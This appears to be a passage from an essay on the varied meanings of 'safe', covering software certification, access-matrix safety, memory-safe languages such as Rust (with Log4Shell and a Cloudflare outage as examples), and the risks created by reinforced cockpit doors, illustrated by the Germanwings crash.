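His second complaint was about the evaluation level, EAL4. He compared an evaluation at that level to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. In his view, the rating "says absolutely nothing about the quality of the software itself", because evaluators don't have to examine the software at all. In the mailing-list thread *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) also accused the Common Criteria community of "grade inflation". He thought it described its levels a little too generously because it feared people would find assurance impossibly difficult.

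The blog post *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) corrects Shapiro's claim that nobody has to look at the software. The official evaluation method for EAL4 requires evaluators to examine a subset of the code, and to keep sampling if the first sample worries them. The evaluator decides how large the subset is, and a small one could easily miss a flaw like the one behind Blaster. Microsoft overstated the scrutiny when it credited the laboratory with "exhaustive testing at the source-code level".

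Jarvis largely agrees that the profile was inadequate for a machine on the internet, but asks who ever claimed otherwise. He regards the Common Criteria as a tool for buyers to specify what they need and for developers to specify what their product protects, and how. He argues that it isn't the framework's fault if people compare products by their EAL numbers alone.

This seems right about the framework. Shapiro could discredit the certificate in a few pages because the NSA had published the assumptions behind it. If Microsoft had only called Windows 2000 "secure", he would have had no stated assumptions to challenge. NIAP also disclosed in its report that Windows 2000 lacked one kind of audit selection that a strict reading of the profile required, and explained why it accepted the product anyway, so a reader who disagrees can dispute the reasoning.

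But a checkable claim helps only people who check it. Microsoft's announcement gave the level but not the name of the profile, which a reader needs to learn which attacker the level refers to. Jarvis also mentions a January 2000 American policy that required evaluation for products handling national security information. Under such a rule, a vendor needs a certificate to make the sale, whether or not the profile behind it matches the customer's network. *Redmond Channel Partner* called Windows 2000 "securable", which is a better description than "secure" because an organization could make it secure by installing it as specified and meeting the conditions.

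### Profiles and levels today

American practice has since moved towards Shapiro's view that the profile matters more than the number. NIAP now evaluates products against detailed profiles, each with its own tests, and no longer offers a choice of assurance levels. STOP 8.8.2, a BAE Systems operating system, for example, was certified in September 2023. *Comparing certificates*, from the sec-certs database of security certificates, lists its level as "PP_OS_V4.2.1", which is the name of a profile.

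That profile, for general-purpose operating systems, lists the threats its predecessor lacked, including an attacker elsewhere on the network, an eavesdropper, a compromised application that feeds malicious input to the operating system, and someone who gets brief physical access to the device. It still assumes that the user isn't hostile, but adds that malicious software could act in the user's name. The system therefore has to confine such software, even when an honest employee let it in by opening an infected attachment.

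The European Union still uses levels but defines them by the type of attacker. Its certification scheme, the EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025. It issues certificates at two levels defined in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. "Substantial" covers attacks by people with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The level a product can get depends on how demanding the evaluators' search for weaknesses was. A buyer can now learn something about the assumed attacker from the label alone, but still has to read the security target to find out which assets and functions the certificate covers.

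### Safe for a particular right

Even if Windows 2000 had contained no flaws, its users could still have set permissions that gave the wrong person access to a file. The NSA's profile requires *discretionary access control*, in which authorized users decide who else may use what they own. In Windows 2000, each file can carry a list of people the system should allow or refuse. SAIC's document specifies that the system refuses everyone if the list is empty but allows everyone if the file has no list.

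Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied such arrangements in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described the state of a system by an *access matrix*, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the rights that the one has over the other in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. Here is a small one:

| | Payroll | Rota |
|---|---|---|
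| Ana | own, read | read |
| Ben | read, deputy | read, write |
| Carl | none | read |

Suppose there are two commands. *Grant* lets anyone with "own" over a file give any person "read" over it. *Take over* lets anyone with "deputy" over a file acquire "own" over it.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman call a state *safe for a right* if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it. Ana owns the payroll file, so she is entitled to let Carl read it. We exclude such cases by first deleting the trusted users from the matrix. With Ana's row gone, the state is still unsafe for "read", because Ben can take over the payroll file and then grant Carl access. It is safe for "write" and "deputy", because neither command grants those rights. Without the *take over* command, it would also be safe for "read", because nobody left in the matrix would own a file.

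The definition sets the tolerable level at zero, since a single bad sequence makes the state unsafe, however unlikely anyone is to carry it out. It otherwise resembles the five-part claim. The hazard is the spread of one named right, and the conditions include the commands and the list of people to trust.

A computer can settle the question for the small matrix by checking every case. Two people, two files and four rights make 16 entries, each present or absent, so there are at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 matrices. But real systems also have commands that create new users and files, so the matrix can grow without limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether that matrix is safe for a given right.

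Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a user in the matrix, and rights in the cells record the symbols, the order of the squares and the machine's current state. Commands imitate the machine's steps and create a new user whenever it needs more tape. One right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore always decide whether a Turing machine will halt, and Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no algorithm can do that.

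The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but someone may still be able to prove a particular system safe. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that safety is decidable when each command makes only one elementary change to the matrix, and also when commands can't create anything. A designer who wants a guarantee can accept restrictions like these to get it.

Even a proof that the system is safe for "read" would not protect the payroll figures. Without the *take over* command, Carl could never gain the right to read the payroll file. But Ben could still read it and copy the figures into the rota, where Carl can see them, without changing any entry in the matrix.

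## Memory-safe programming languages

The Blaster worm got into Windows 2000 through a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for some data. Programmers call a language *memory-safe* if it prevents errors of this kind. As in "child-safe", the first word names what is protected, but programmers often drop it and speak of "safe languages" and "safe code". Outsiders then expect more protection than a memory-safe language provides, since a program written in one can still stop working, lose data or let an attacker take control.

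### Two kinds of memory error

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. Suppose a server tests its connections by repeating back any word a visitor sends. The visitor sends the word and its length, and the server stores the word in cells 0 to 3. The next four cells happen to hold a customer's PIN:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | B | I | R | D | 7 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

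An attacker sends a server the word "BIRD" but gives its length as 8. If the server's program is written in C, as much of the world's system software still is, and doesn't check the length, it reads eight cells of memory and sends back "BIRD7291", revealing the four characters stored after the word. Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and keys on web servers in 2014, worked in much the same way. Writing past the end can be worse, because an attacker may be able to overwrite the data that determine which instructions the program runs next.

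The other common error is to use memory after giving it up. When the server has answered the visitor, it *frees* cells 0 to 3, and the system may then store another customer's PIN there. If some routine still uses the old address, it will read the PIN and treat it as the visitor's word.

Carbon's *Safety*, a glossary for an experimental language intended to succeed C++, defines *spatial safety* as protection against accessing memory out of bounds and *temporal safety* as protection against accessing memory outside its lifetime. In C and C++, both errors are *undefined behaviour*, meaning the language's rules do not limit what the program may do next.

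### How Rust prevents them

Rust, which reached version 1.0 in May 2015, prevents the first error with *bounds checks*. It stores the length of each buffer and compares any requested position with that length. If the position is out of range, the program *panics*, which normally means it stops instead of reading the neighbouring cell.

For freed memory, Rust relies on *ownership*, which the compiler checks before the program ever runs. (A compiler translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine.) Each value has one owner, and Rust frees the value when its owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference, but no reference may outlive the owner. Here is a program that breaks the rule:

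```
let r;
{
    let word = String::from("BIRD");
    r = &word;
}
println!("{}", r);
```

The variable `word` exists only between the inner braces, so Rust frees its memory at the closing brace. The last line would print the word through `r`, which still refers to that memory. The compiler rejects the program with an error that `word` does not live long enough.

Another rule lets either many references read a value or one reference change it, but never both at once. This stops one part of a program from moving data while another is reading it. It also prevents *data races*, in which parallel parts of a program use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it.

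The compiler can't always determine whether a program obeys the rules. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* explains that in such cases the compiler rejects the program, even though it may be valid. A programmer who needs such a program, or who has to control hardware directly, can put the code in a block marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for it.

Rust's guarantee fits easily into the five-part claim. The system is a program in Rust, the asset is the contents of its memory, the hazard is access to the wrong cells or to freed ones, and the tolerable level is zero. The conditions are that the compiler and every unsafe block work correctly. Java offers a similar guarantee by other means. It checks bounds while the program runs, and a *garbage collector* frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it.

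### The evidence from Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, provides good evidence that this narrow claim is useful. In 2019, when the Android team began favouring memory-safe languages for new code, memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) put the share for 2024 at 24%. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that it had fallen below 20% for the first time.

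The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports. Their falling share of each year's vulnerabilities therefore doesn't just reflect growth in other kinds of flaw. The 2024 count was 27 after the September security bulletin, and Google extrapolated it to 36 for the full year. Vander Stoep published the 2025 figure in November and argued that Android's 90-day window for fixes made it nearly final. That figure covers Google's own code and third-party open-source code, in both memory-safe and unsafe languages.

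Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so the fall needs explaining. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the old ones. If the average flaw survives for 2.5 years and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the fraction left after five years is

**e^(−5/2.5) ≈ 0.135**

Five-year-old code would then have about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Google also cites an independent study in which flaws had longer lifetimes, which gives a factor of 3.4. Either way, a team can reduce the number of flaws without rewriting most of its old code if it writes enough of its new code in a memory-safe language.

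Google was also improving the safety of its older code during these years and says this may have helped, so the improvement may not be due to Rust alone. A direct comparison of the languages gives stronger evidence. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one vulnerability is uncertain, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even with fifty more vulnerabilities, the rate would be only about ten per million, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

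That one flaw was a buffer overflow in an unsafe block, in software that decodes images. The Android team caught it before release. Even if they had missed it, Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable, because the allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible regions, and a program that tries to read or write there crashes. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, so the condition that these blocks are correct applies to only a small part of the code, which reviewers can find by searching for the word "unsafe".

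Google also observes that memory-safety vulnerabilities tend to be more severe than others and easier to exploit remotely, so removing them reduces the danger by more than their share of the total. Still, more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were of other kinds.

### What Rust allows

Rust's official list, *Behavior not considered unsafe*, includes deadlocks (parts of a program wait for one another forever), memory leaks (a program never gives back memory it has finished with), arithmetic overflow and logic errors. A Rust handbook for writers of unsafe code has a similar list of things that are "safe", which ends with "Delete the production database". According to the handbook, a program that does any of these is probably incorrect, but preventing them in every case would be impractical.

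A contributor to the forum thread *Is memory leak considered safe in long time running service in Rust* describes how a "safe" overflow could be dangerous. A program stores a craft's height as a 16-bit number, which can be at most 65,535. When the craft climbs from 65,000 to 66,000, the stored number in an ordinary release build wraps round to 66,000 − 65,536 = 464. The program is supposed to destroy the craft if it sinks below 50,000, so it destroys a craft that is actually at 66,000. The program never accesses the wrong memory, and Rust's rules define the result of the addition exactly.

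Leaks got onto the list because of a bug. In early 2015, Rust's standard library let a parent task start a parallel child task that could use the parent's memory. The parent held a guard object. When Rust disposed of the guard, it ran the guard's clean-up code, called a *destructor*, which made the parent wait for the child to finish before freeing the memory.

A programmer known as arielb1 found that a program could leak the guard. If two objects each hold a counted reference to the other, neither count reaches zero, so Rust never disposes of them or anything they contain. If the guard was in such a loop, the parent could free its memory while the child was still reading it. Beingessner (2015), in *Pre-Pooping Your Pants With Rust*, called this a very serious claim because the library marked all the relevant functions as safe.

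Rust's developers could have guaranteed that destructors always run, either by forbidding such loops or by keeping certain objects out of them. They instead adopted a proposal under which a destructor may never run, and library authors must keep their code memory-safe even then. The proposal also removed the "unsafe" label from `forget`, a function that discards an object without cleaning up, on the ground that the label is meant to indicate memory unsafety, not to deter use in general. This Week in Rust (2015) announced the approval on 18 May, three days after the release of version 1.0. *Changing the rules of Rust*, a later essay by without.boats, describes the decision as made "in some haste".

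The decision gave library authors more work. One standard tool removes items from a list and relies on a destructor to close the gaps. An example in the Rust handbook shows that if a program abandoned the tool halfway through without running the destructor, it could read an item whose memory Rust had already freed. The library avoids this by setting the list's length to zero before it removes anything and restoring the correct length at the end. If the destructor never runs, the program loses some items but can't reach freed memory. The reactor program uses the same precaution when it marks every measurement as over the limit before checking it.

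### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that logs events such as failed sign-in attempts. In July 2013, a member of the open-source community requested a feature that would let Log4j look up data through a Java directory service, and supplied the code. The volunteers who maintained Log4j reviewed and accepted the addition, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel. Thousands of other software packages came to include the library.

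Log4j searched the messages it recorded for a special expression containing an address. When it found one, it contacted the address and could load and run Java code from there. An attacker therefore only had to get the expression into a log, for instance by typing it as a user name on a sign-in page. The website would reject the sign-in but record the name, and Log4j would then fetch and run the attacker's program. *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), the official announcement, said that the next version switched the behaviour off by default.

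An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, now known as Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. It received the maximum severity score of 10.0 because attacks were easy and required no account or user action. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploit attempts per second, and one American government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it had no authoritative figures. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) still calls the flaw a persistent threat.

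Java protects against access to the wrong memory, and no such access occurred. The hazard that did occur was a program running instructions supplied by a stranger, through a feature that worked as its author had designed it. Rust would not have ruled this out either, since a Rust program can download a file and run it as a separate process without a single unsafe block. Gaynor, in *Defining the memory safe problem*, accepts that a language cannot address such errors of logic. Some people argue that safe languages reduce these errors indirectly by letting programmers express their intentions better, but Gaynor says that this has no empirical support so far.

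A buffer overflow can cause the same harm by giving an attacker control of the machine. A memory-safe language rules out this route to that harm but leaves others open, just as the cap on the fever syrup doesn't stop two parents from each giving a dose.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare relays and filters traffic for a large number of websites. On 18 November 2025 many of them showed visitors an error page for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed explanation the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019.

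One of Cloudflare's services uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the *features*, or traits of a request, that the model uses, and Cloudflare sends out a fresh copy every few minutes. At 11:05 that morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that produced the file then returned results for some tables twice, so the file listed many features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200, but the faulty file listed more than 200.

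The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling program was written in Rust and checked the limit. In Rust, an operation that can fail returns either a value or an error, and the programmer decides how to handle each. Here the programmer had used `unwrap`, which takes the value if there is one and panics if there is an error. The program panicked, and visitors got the error page. *Language guarantees*, from the French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, points out that unwrapping an empty value is well defined, because the language handles the error by panicking. The same is true of unwrapping an error, so Cloudflare's program was memory-safe throughout.

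The program was protected against the hazard of writing more features than its reserved memory could hold, which in C might have corrupted adjacent memory. The hazard that occurred was the loss of the service. Carbon's glossary describes stopping immediately, or *fail-stop*, as a common way to keep an attacker from exploiting a bug. Whether stopping also protects people depends on what they need from the program. Shutting down a nuclear reactor unnecessarily means losing electricity, but Cloudflare's customers were paying for a program that kept running.

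The alternative was not obviously better. Cloudflare's older traffic software, which some customers still used, kept running with the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore turned away many human visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. The best remedy is to reject the bad file and keep the last good one. No language can do this by itself, because somebody has to decide that an old file is better than none. The first item on Cloudflare's list of improvements is to check the files it generates as strictly as those from users.

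### Safety properties

Theorists of computing use "safety" in another sense, which goes back to Leslie Lamport in 1977. A *safety property* holds if a specified bad thing never happens, and a *liveness property* holds if a specified good thing eventually does. For traffic lights at a crossing, "the two roads never have green at the same time" is a safety property, and "every waiting car eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property. Lights that stay red forever satisfy the safety property but not the liveness property.

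Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction exact in 1985. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it:

- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Once both roads have had green together, nothing that happens later undoes it.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. However long a car has waited, the light may still turn green.

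They also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the program eventually gives the right answer and never a wrong one" combines "it never gives a wrong answer" with "it eventually gives the right one".

Memory safety is a safety property, since the first access to a wrong cell violates it permanently. The access-matrix question of whether a right can ever reach a new cell also concerns a safety property. "The program eventually frees all the memory it has finished with" is a liveness property, so there is no moment at which a leaking program has definitely failed. But the formal distinction doesn't match Rust's, since freedom from deadlock is a safety property that Rust doesn't guarantee. Adding a deadline also turns a liveness property into a safety property. Ten seconds without an answer permanently violates "the program answers every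 request within ten seconds", as would have happened in Cloudflare's outage.

The definition doesn't require the bad thing to harm anyone, so "the program never prints the letter Q" qualifies as a safety property. The term specifies the hazard exactly and sets the tolerable level at zero, but does not specify who or what is at risk.

### The dispute over the word

Peter Ladkin, who described the program that was safe but not secure, objected to the programmers' usage on a mailing list for safety engineers. Ladkin (2017), in *"Safe" and "Unsafe" Languages*, said it was unclear to him what scientific assertion anyone makes by calling a language "safe". If it means that programs in the language never fail while running, he doubted that any practical general-purpose language could qualify, since it would have to rule out every division by zero in advance. For him, safety belongs to a whole system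 and depends essentially on the environment in which the program runs. He had no objection to "type-safe" or "memory-safe", which refer to specific properties. (A *type-safe* language prevents a program from treating one kind of data as another, such as a number as an address.)

Ladkin added that he didn't know exactly what "memory-safe" meant, but presumed it included the absence of leaks. Rust's developers had decided twenty months earlier that memory safety does not rule out leaks. If an expert on safety terminology could guess wrong, readers need a list of what the qualifier covers.

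*"Safe" and "Unsafe" Languages* (Littlewood, 2017) quotes in full a reply from Drew Rae of Griffith University. Rae acknowledged that computer scientists need precise terms, but warned that giving an everyday word a narrow definition doesn't change what it means to everybody else. He distinguished between meeting safety properties, meeting safety requirements and being safe, and said that no two of these are exactly the same.

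The dispute has since reached the committee that standardizes C++, which is under pressure to make the language safer. In *What is "Safety"?*, McDougall (2025) asks fellow members not to use "safe" or "safety" unhyphenated. He separates *language safety*, which covers whatever a language can enforce, from *functional safety*, which he describes as software that doesn't harm "your Grandma". His example is an instruction to store a number at position 42 of a list. If the list is empty, a memory-safe language stops the program. If the list has a hundred places, the language allows the instruction, but only the program's designer can know whether 42 was the right position.

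McDougall also argues that a program with undefined behaviour can be functionally safe in practice, if engineers test it long enough on the hardware it will use. This argument is plausible for a machine that faces only ordinary wear and weather, but much weaker for anything connected to a network, because attackers look for inputs that the tests missed. McDougall has a stake in the terminology, since he wants C++ to adopt *contract checks*, in which programmers write down conditions that must hold while the program runs. He asks colleagues who care only about language safety not to derail such features. One can accept his distinction without sharing his view of contracts.

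The case for keeping the established usage is strongest for Rust's keyword `unsafe`. Programmers use it to tell the compiler and reviewers that they have taken over the job of checking memory. If it also covered leaks, overflow and logic errors, they would have to put it around nearly everything, and reviewers could no longer use it to find the few lines that need attention. Some Rust programmers did want a broader definition, according to an essay on the language's open questions that is also called *Unsafe Rust*. The narrow meaning also has a fairly exact definition. *Safety, threadsafety*, a guide for experienced programmers, says it generally means that a program "does what the programmer wrote, or crashes".

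These arguments justify using "safe" as a technical term within a programming language, but not telling a hospital that its new software is safe because it is written in Rust. Carbon's glossary makes a sensible compromise by using unqualified "safety" for the safety of a whole system, including the people who use it, and "code safety" or "memory safety" for the narrower ideas. This is close to ISO/IEC's advice to replace "safe" with a more informative word.

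Even the meaning of "memory safety" varies from one language to another. Rust guarantees that there are no data races. Carbon's definition of a memory-safe language requires preventing only those data races that would also let the program use memory outside its lifetime, because its developers see no evidence that security requires more.

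## The reinforced cockpit door

The one-time pad leaves a message as easy to alter as it was before, but some protective measures make another danger worse. Since the early 2000s, airliners have had cockpit doors strong enough to keep hijackers away from the controls. On Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015, such a door kept the captain out while his co-pilot flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

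### A door against hijackers

On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized the controls of four American airliners, and nearly 3,000 people died. Passengers who weren't terrorists could also endanger a flight. Less than a year earlier, a mentally ill passenger had stormed the cockpit of a British Airways jumbo jet on its way to Nairobi. The aircraft stalled during the struggle before the crew regained control.

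The *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French authority that investigated the Germanwings crash, describes how regulators responded to the 2001 attacks. The American Secretary of Transportation formed a team that included aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants. The team judged that the safety problems a stronger door might cause were small compared with the danger of an intruder in the cockpit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. According to Infobae's *La segunda barrera que nació del 11-S* (2026), the FAA told airlines to reinforce the doors of new and existing passenger aircraft before April 2003.

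The international standard now requires the cockpit door of a large passenger aircraft to withstand small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry. The pilots must be able to lock and unlock it from either seat. Regulators later refined the rules to address a sudden loss of cabin pressure, a faulty lock, rescue after a crash, and pilots who lose consciousness.

### Who can open it

On the Germanwings Airbus A320, the pilots controlled the cockpit door lock with a switch between their seats. Crew members in the cabin could ask to enter by typing a code on a keypad, and cameras showed the pilots who was outside. An ordinary code sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. An emergency code, for use if the pilots seemed to have collapsed, sounded it for up to 15 seconds.

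| Code | What the pilots do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Choose "unlock" | The door unlocks |
| Ordinary | Nothing | The door stays locked |
| Emergency | Nothing for 15 seconds | The door unlocks for five seconds |
| Either | Choose "lock" | The door stays locked, and the keypad stops working for five minutes |

The 15-second wait gives conscious pilots time to refuse entry with the switch, which matters if a hijacker has forced the emergency code out of the crew. If both pilots are unconscious, nobody touches the switch, and a flight attendant with the code can get in. But the lock works the same way whether a pilot is shutting out a hijacker or the captain.

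### Germanwings flight 9525

The flight left Barcelona for Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. It had been cruising at 38,000 feet for about three minutes when the captain left the cockpit. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest available value, and the aircraft began to descend.

The captain had been out of the cockpit for a little over four minutes when the buzzer sounded for one second. Over the next five minutes, somebody called the cockpit four times on the cabin interphone, and the voice recorder picked up knocking six times. A muffled voice asked for the door to be opened, and then there were violent blows on the door. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. The co-pilot's breathing is audible on the recording until seven seconds before the aircraft hit the mountain, ten minutes and 42 seconds after the captain left.

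The single short buzz matches the ordinary code. The emergency code would have sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds unless the co-pilot had moved the switch. Entering the emergency code probably wouldn't have saved anyone, because the co-pilot was conscious and could have used the switch to keep the door locked. The BEA found no system fault that contributed to the crash. The door worked as its designers had intended, since nobody in the cabin could break it down or overrule the pilot inside.

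The co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms. Two weeks earlier, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the airline or the authorities. The BEA attributes the crash to his deliberate act and to a medical certification system that relied on pilots to report their own illnesses.

Aviation normally relies on a second pilot to protect passengers if one falls ill. Under the "1% rule", medical standards accept a chance of about 1% a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other can take over. The BEA points out that this works only if the other pilot is in the cockpit and the ill one isn't endangering the aircraft. It suggests that the target for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash should be at least a hundred times stricter, or 0.01%. On flight 9525, passengers lost the protection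 of a second pilot once the captain left the cockpit, because the locked door kept him out.

### LAM Mozambique flight 470

The same thing had happened sixteen months earlier. On 29 November 2013, an Embraer 190 belonging to LAM Mozambique Airlines was flying from Maputo to Luanda at 38,000 feet when the first officer left for the lavatory. The Namibian Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2014) uses the recorder data to show that someone in the cockpit lowered the target altitude in three steps to 592 feet, below ground level, and later opened the speed brakes. There was repeated banging on the door during the descent. The aircraft crashed in a Namibian national park about seven minutes after the descent began, killing all 33 people on board.

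The investigators tested the sequence in a flight simulator, which behaved very much as the aircraft had. AeroInside's *LAM E190 over Botswana/Namibia on Nov 29th 2013, captain intentionally crashed aircraft* quotes their final report, which attributes the crash to inputs by the person believed to be the captain. The only contributing factor the report lists is that the crew broke a company procedure by leaving one person alone in the cockpit.

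The Namibian investigators wrote in their interim report of 1 December 2014 that they were reviewing threats from both sides of the cockpit door. They had therefore identified the hazard in an official document less than four months before the Germanwings crash, but the door and its lock were still the same when the captain left the cockpit.

### One lock, two safety claims

Both crashes are consistent with the claim that the door protects an airliner from hijackers. That claim concerns a different hazard and depends on different conditions:

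| | Attacker in the cabin | Pilot alone at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| System | An airliner with a reinforced door | The same airliner |
| Asset | People on board and on the ground | The same people |
| Hazard | Someone from the cabin seizes the controls | The pilot crashes on purpose |
| Conditions | The door is closed, and the pilots inside want to land safely | The door is closed, and the other pilot is outside |
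| Effect of the power to refuse entry | Keeps an attacker out | Keeps a rescuer out |

The tolerable level of risk could be the same for both claims, since the possible harm in each case is the loss of the aircraft. In the formula R = e × o × u × s, the door lowers o for the first hazard, because an attacker who reaches it is less likely to get through. For the second hazard, the door raises u, the probability that nobody averts the harm in time.

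The two hazards differ in which side of the door the dangerous person is on. The distinction between accident and intent doesn't separate the two claims, because both hazards are deliberate. In March 2012, a JetBlue captain began talking incoherently about religion on a flight from New York to Las Vegas, then walked out of the cockpit. The first officer arranged for an off-duty captain to come in and help. When the disturbed captain tried to return using his code, the door kept him out, and passengers restrained him until the aircraft landed. The door protected people from a pilot in this case because he happened to have left the cockpit.

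The BEA says that regulators designed the doors on the assumption that the threat came from outside the cockpit. They had considered that a pilot might collapse but not fully considered an attack by one, although they already knew of such cases. In 1994, for example, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his aircraft into the ground, killing 44 people.

### Countervailing risk

The door is meant to reduce one risk but can increase another, a problem that Graham and Wiener (1995) examined in *Risk vs. Risk* through case studies from health and environmental policy. In their terms, hijacking is the door's *target risk*, and a pilot who locks out a colleague is its *countervailing risk*.

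Wiener (1998) notes in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* that aspirin eases a headache but may upset the stomach, and that hot water used to clean up an oil spill may harm marine life. He thinks that such countervailing risks may be worth accepting, and that risk regulation has almost certainly done more good than harm overall. A regulator should aim for the largest difference between the risk a measure removes and the risk it adds, while also counting the cost of studying side effects.

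Wiener illustrates the choice with a graph that has protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. A curve, the *risk protection frontier*, marks the best combinations people can achieve with the resources they have. Along the curve, more protection against one risk means less against the other. If a captain could always open the door from the cabin, passengers would have more protection from a co-pilot and less from a hijacker who had captured the captain. An innovation can also move the whole curve outwards, so that people gain protection against both risks, an outcome Wiener calls "risk-superior".

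He also explains why institutions tend to create too much countervailing risk. They divide responsibility among specialists, pay more attention to some kinds of hazard than others, respond to the most vocal interest groups, and find side effects costly to study. Uneven attention fits the door best, since regulators were responding to four hijackings on one morning. Divided responsibility fits less well, because the American team brought together designers, airlines and crews and did discuss the door's side effects, although it overlooked one.

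### The two-person rule

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. Under this rule, a flight attendant comes in whenever one of the pilots leaves. Airlines in many countries already did this, and German airlines adopted the rule at short notice.

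The BEA explains that a trained attendant, who isn't expected to fly the aircraft, could unlock the door in an emergency, and that another person's presence might interrupt the narrowed thinking common in someone about to commit suicide. But it also lists crashes that a second person in the cockpit didn't prevent. The co-pilot of the Royal Air Maroc flight was in the cockpit and couldn't counter the captain's actions. On a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, the co-pilot pulled on the control column while the captain pushed it forward with both hands, and 24 people died.

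The two-person rule creates a risk by giving more people access to the cockpit. It also requires two people to change places through an open door when the pilot leaves and again when the pilot returns. EASA's task force found no reported incident caused by an attendant in the cockpit, and recommended in July 2015 that airlines keep the rule and review its benefits after a year. Some airlines added security screening or barred temporary staff from being the second person in the cockpit. A German task force concluded that the rule increased safety, but the pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested that airlines could abolish it.

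In 2016 EASA relaxed its recommendation to let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, and German airlines, including Lufthansa and Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017. The LAM crash had already shown that such a rule gives no protection on a flight where the crew ignores it.

### Why the investigators left the door alone

The BEA considered three ways to let a pilot back in against the wishes of the person inside, or to make leaving unnecessary:

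- A fingerprint reader could open the door for either pilot in an emergency.
- A pilot who goes out could take a key.
- Manufacturers could move the reinforced door behind the front lavatory, so that the lavatory becomes part of the cockpit area.

It recommended none of them. It thought each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and it considered an attack from the cabin a greater threat than another crash like this one. Euronews (2016) reported that the investigators thought it impossible to create a system that would prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. They also didn't recommend making the two-person rule compulsory.

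This reasoning is convincing for the fingerprint reader and the key, because a hijacker who captured the absent pilot would also have the means to open the door. It is weaker for the lavatory. Moving the door would protect pilots from attackers during a lavatory break and keep both pilots on the same side of it, which is the kind of risk-superior change that Wiener describes. The main drawback is that passengers would lose a lavatory. The German task force recommended no short-term change to the lock, but wanted manufacturers to examine this arrangement when they develop new aircraft.

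The BEA focused its eleven recommendations on pilots' health rather than the door. It asked EASA to require specific follow-up for pilots with a history of psychiatric trouble, and called for measures to reduce the financial consequences of losing a licence, clearer rules on when doctors may breach confidentiality, and peer-support programmes for pilots. These measures could reduce the danger from pilots without making the door easier for a hijacker to open. But a pilot can conceal an illness, and the BEA says nobody has shown that closer psychiatric assessment would achieve its 0.01% target. It also warns that extensive testing of every pilot could ground healthy people for long periods.

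### Secondary barriers

A reinforced door offers no protection while it is open, so crews have blocked the aisle with a drinks trolley when a pilot comes out. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers*, a US rule that carries out a 2018 law, requires certain new airliners to have a second barrier for those moments. The barrier is light and retractable. According to Safety+Health's *Airline group asks FAA to postpone rule on secondary cockpit barriers*, it is meant to delay an attacker long enough for the crew to close and lock the door.

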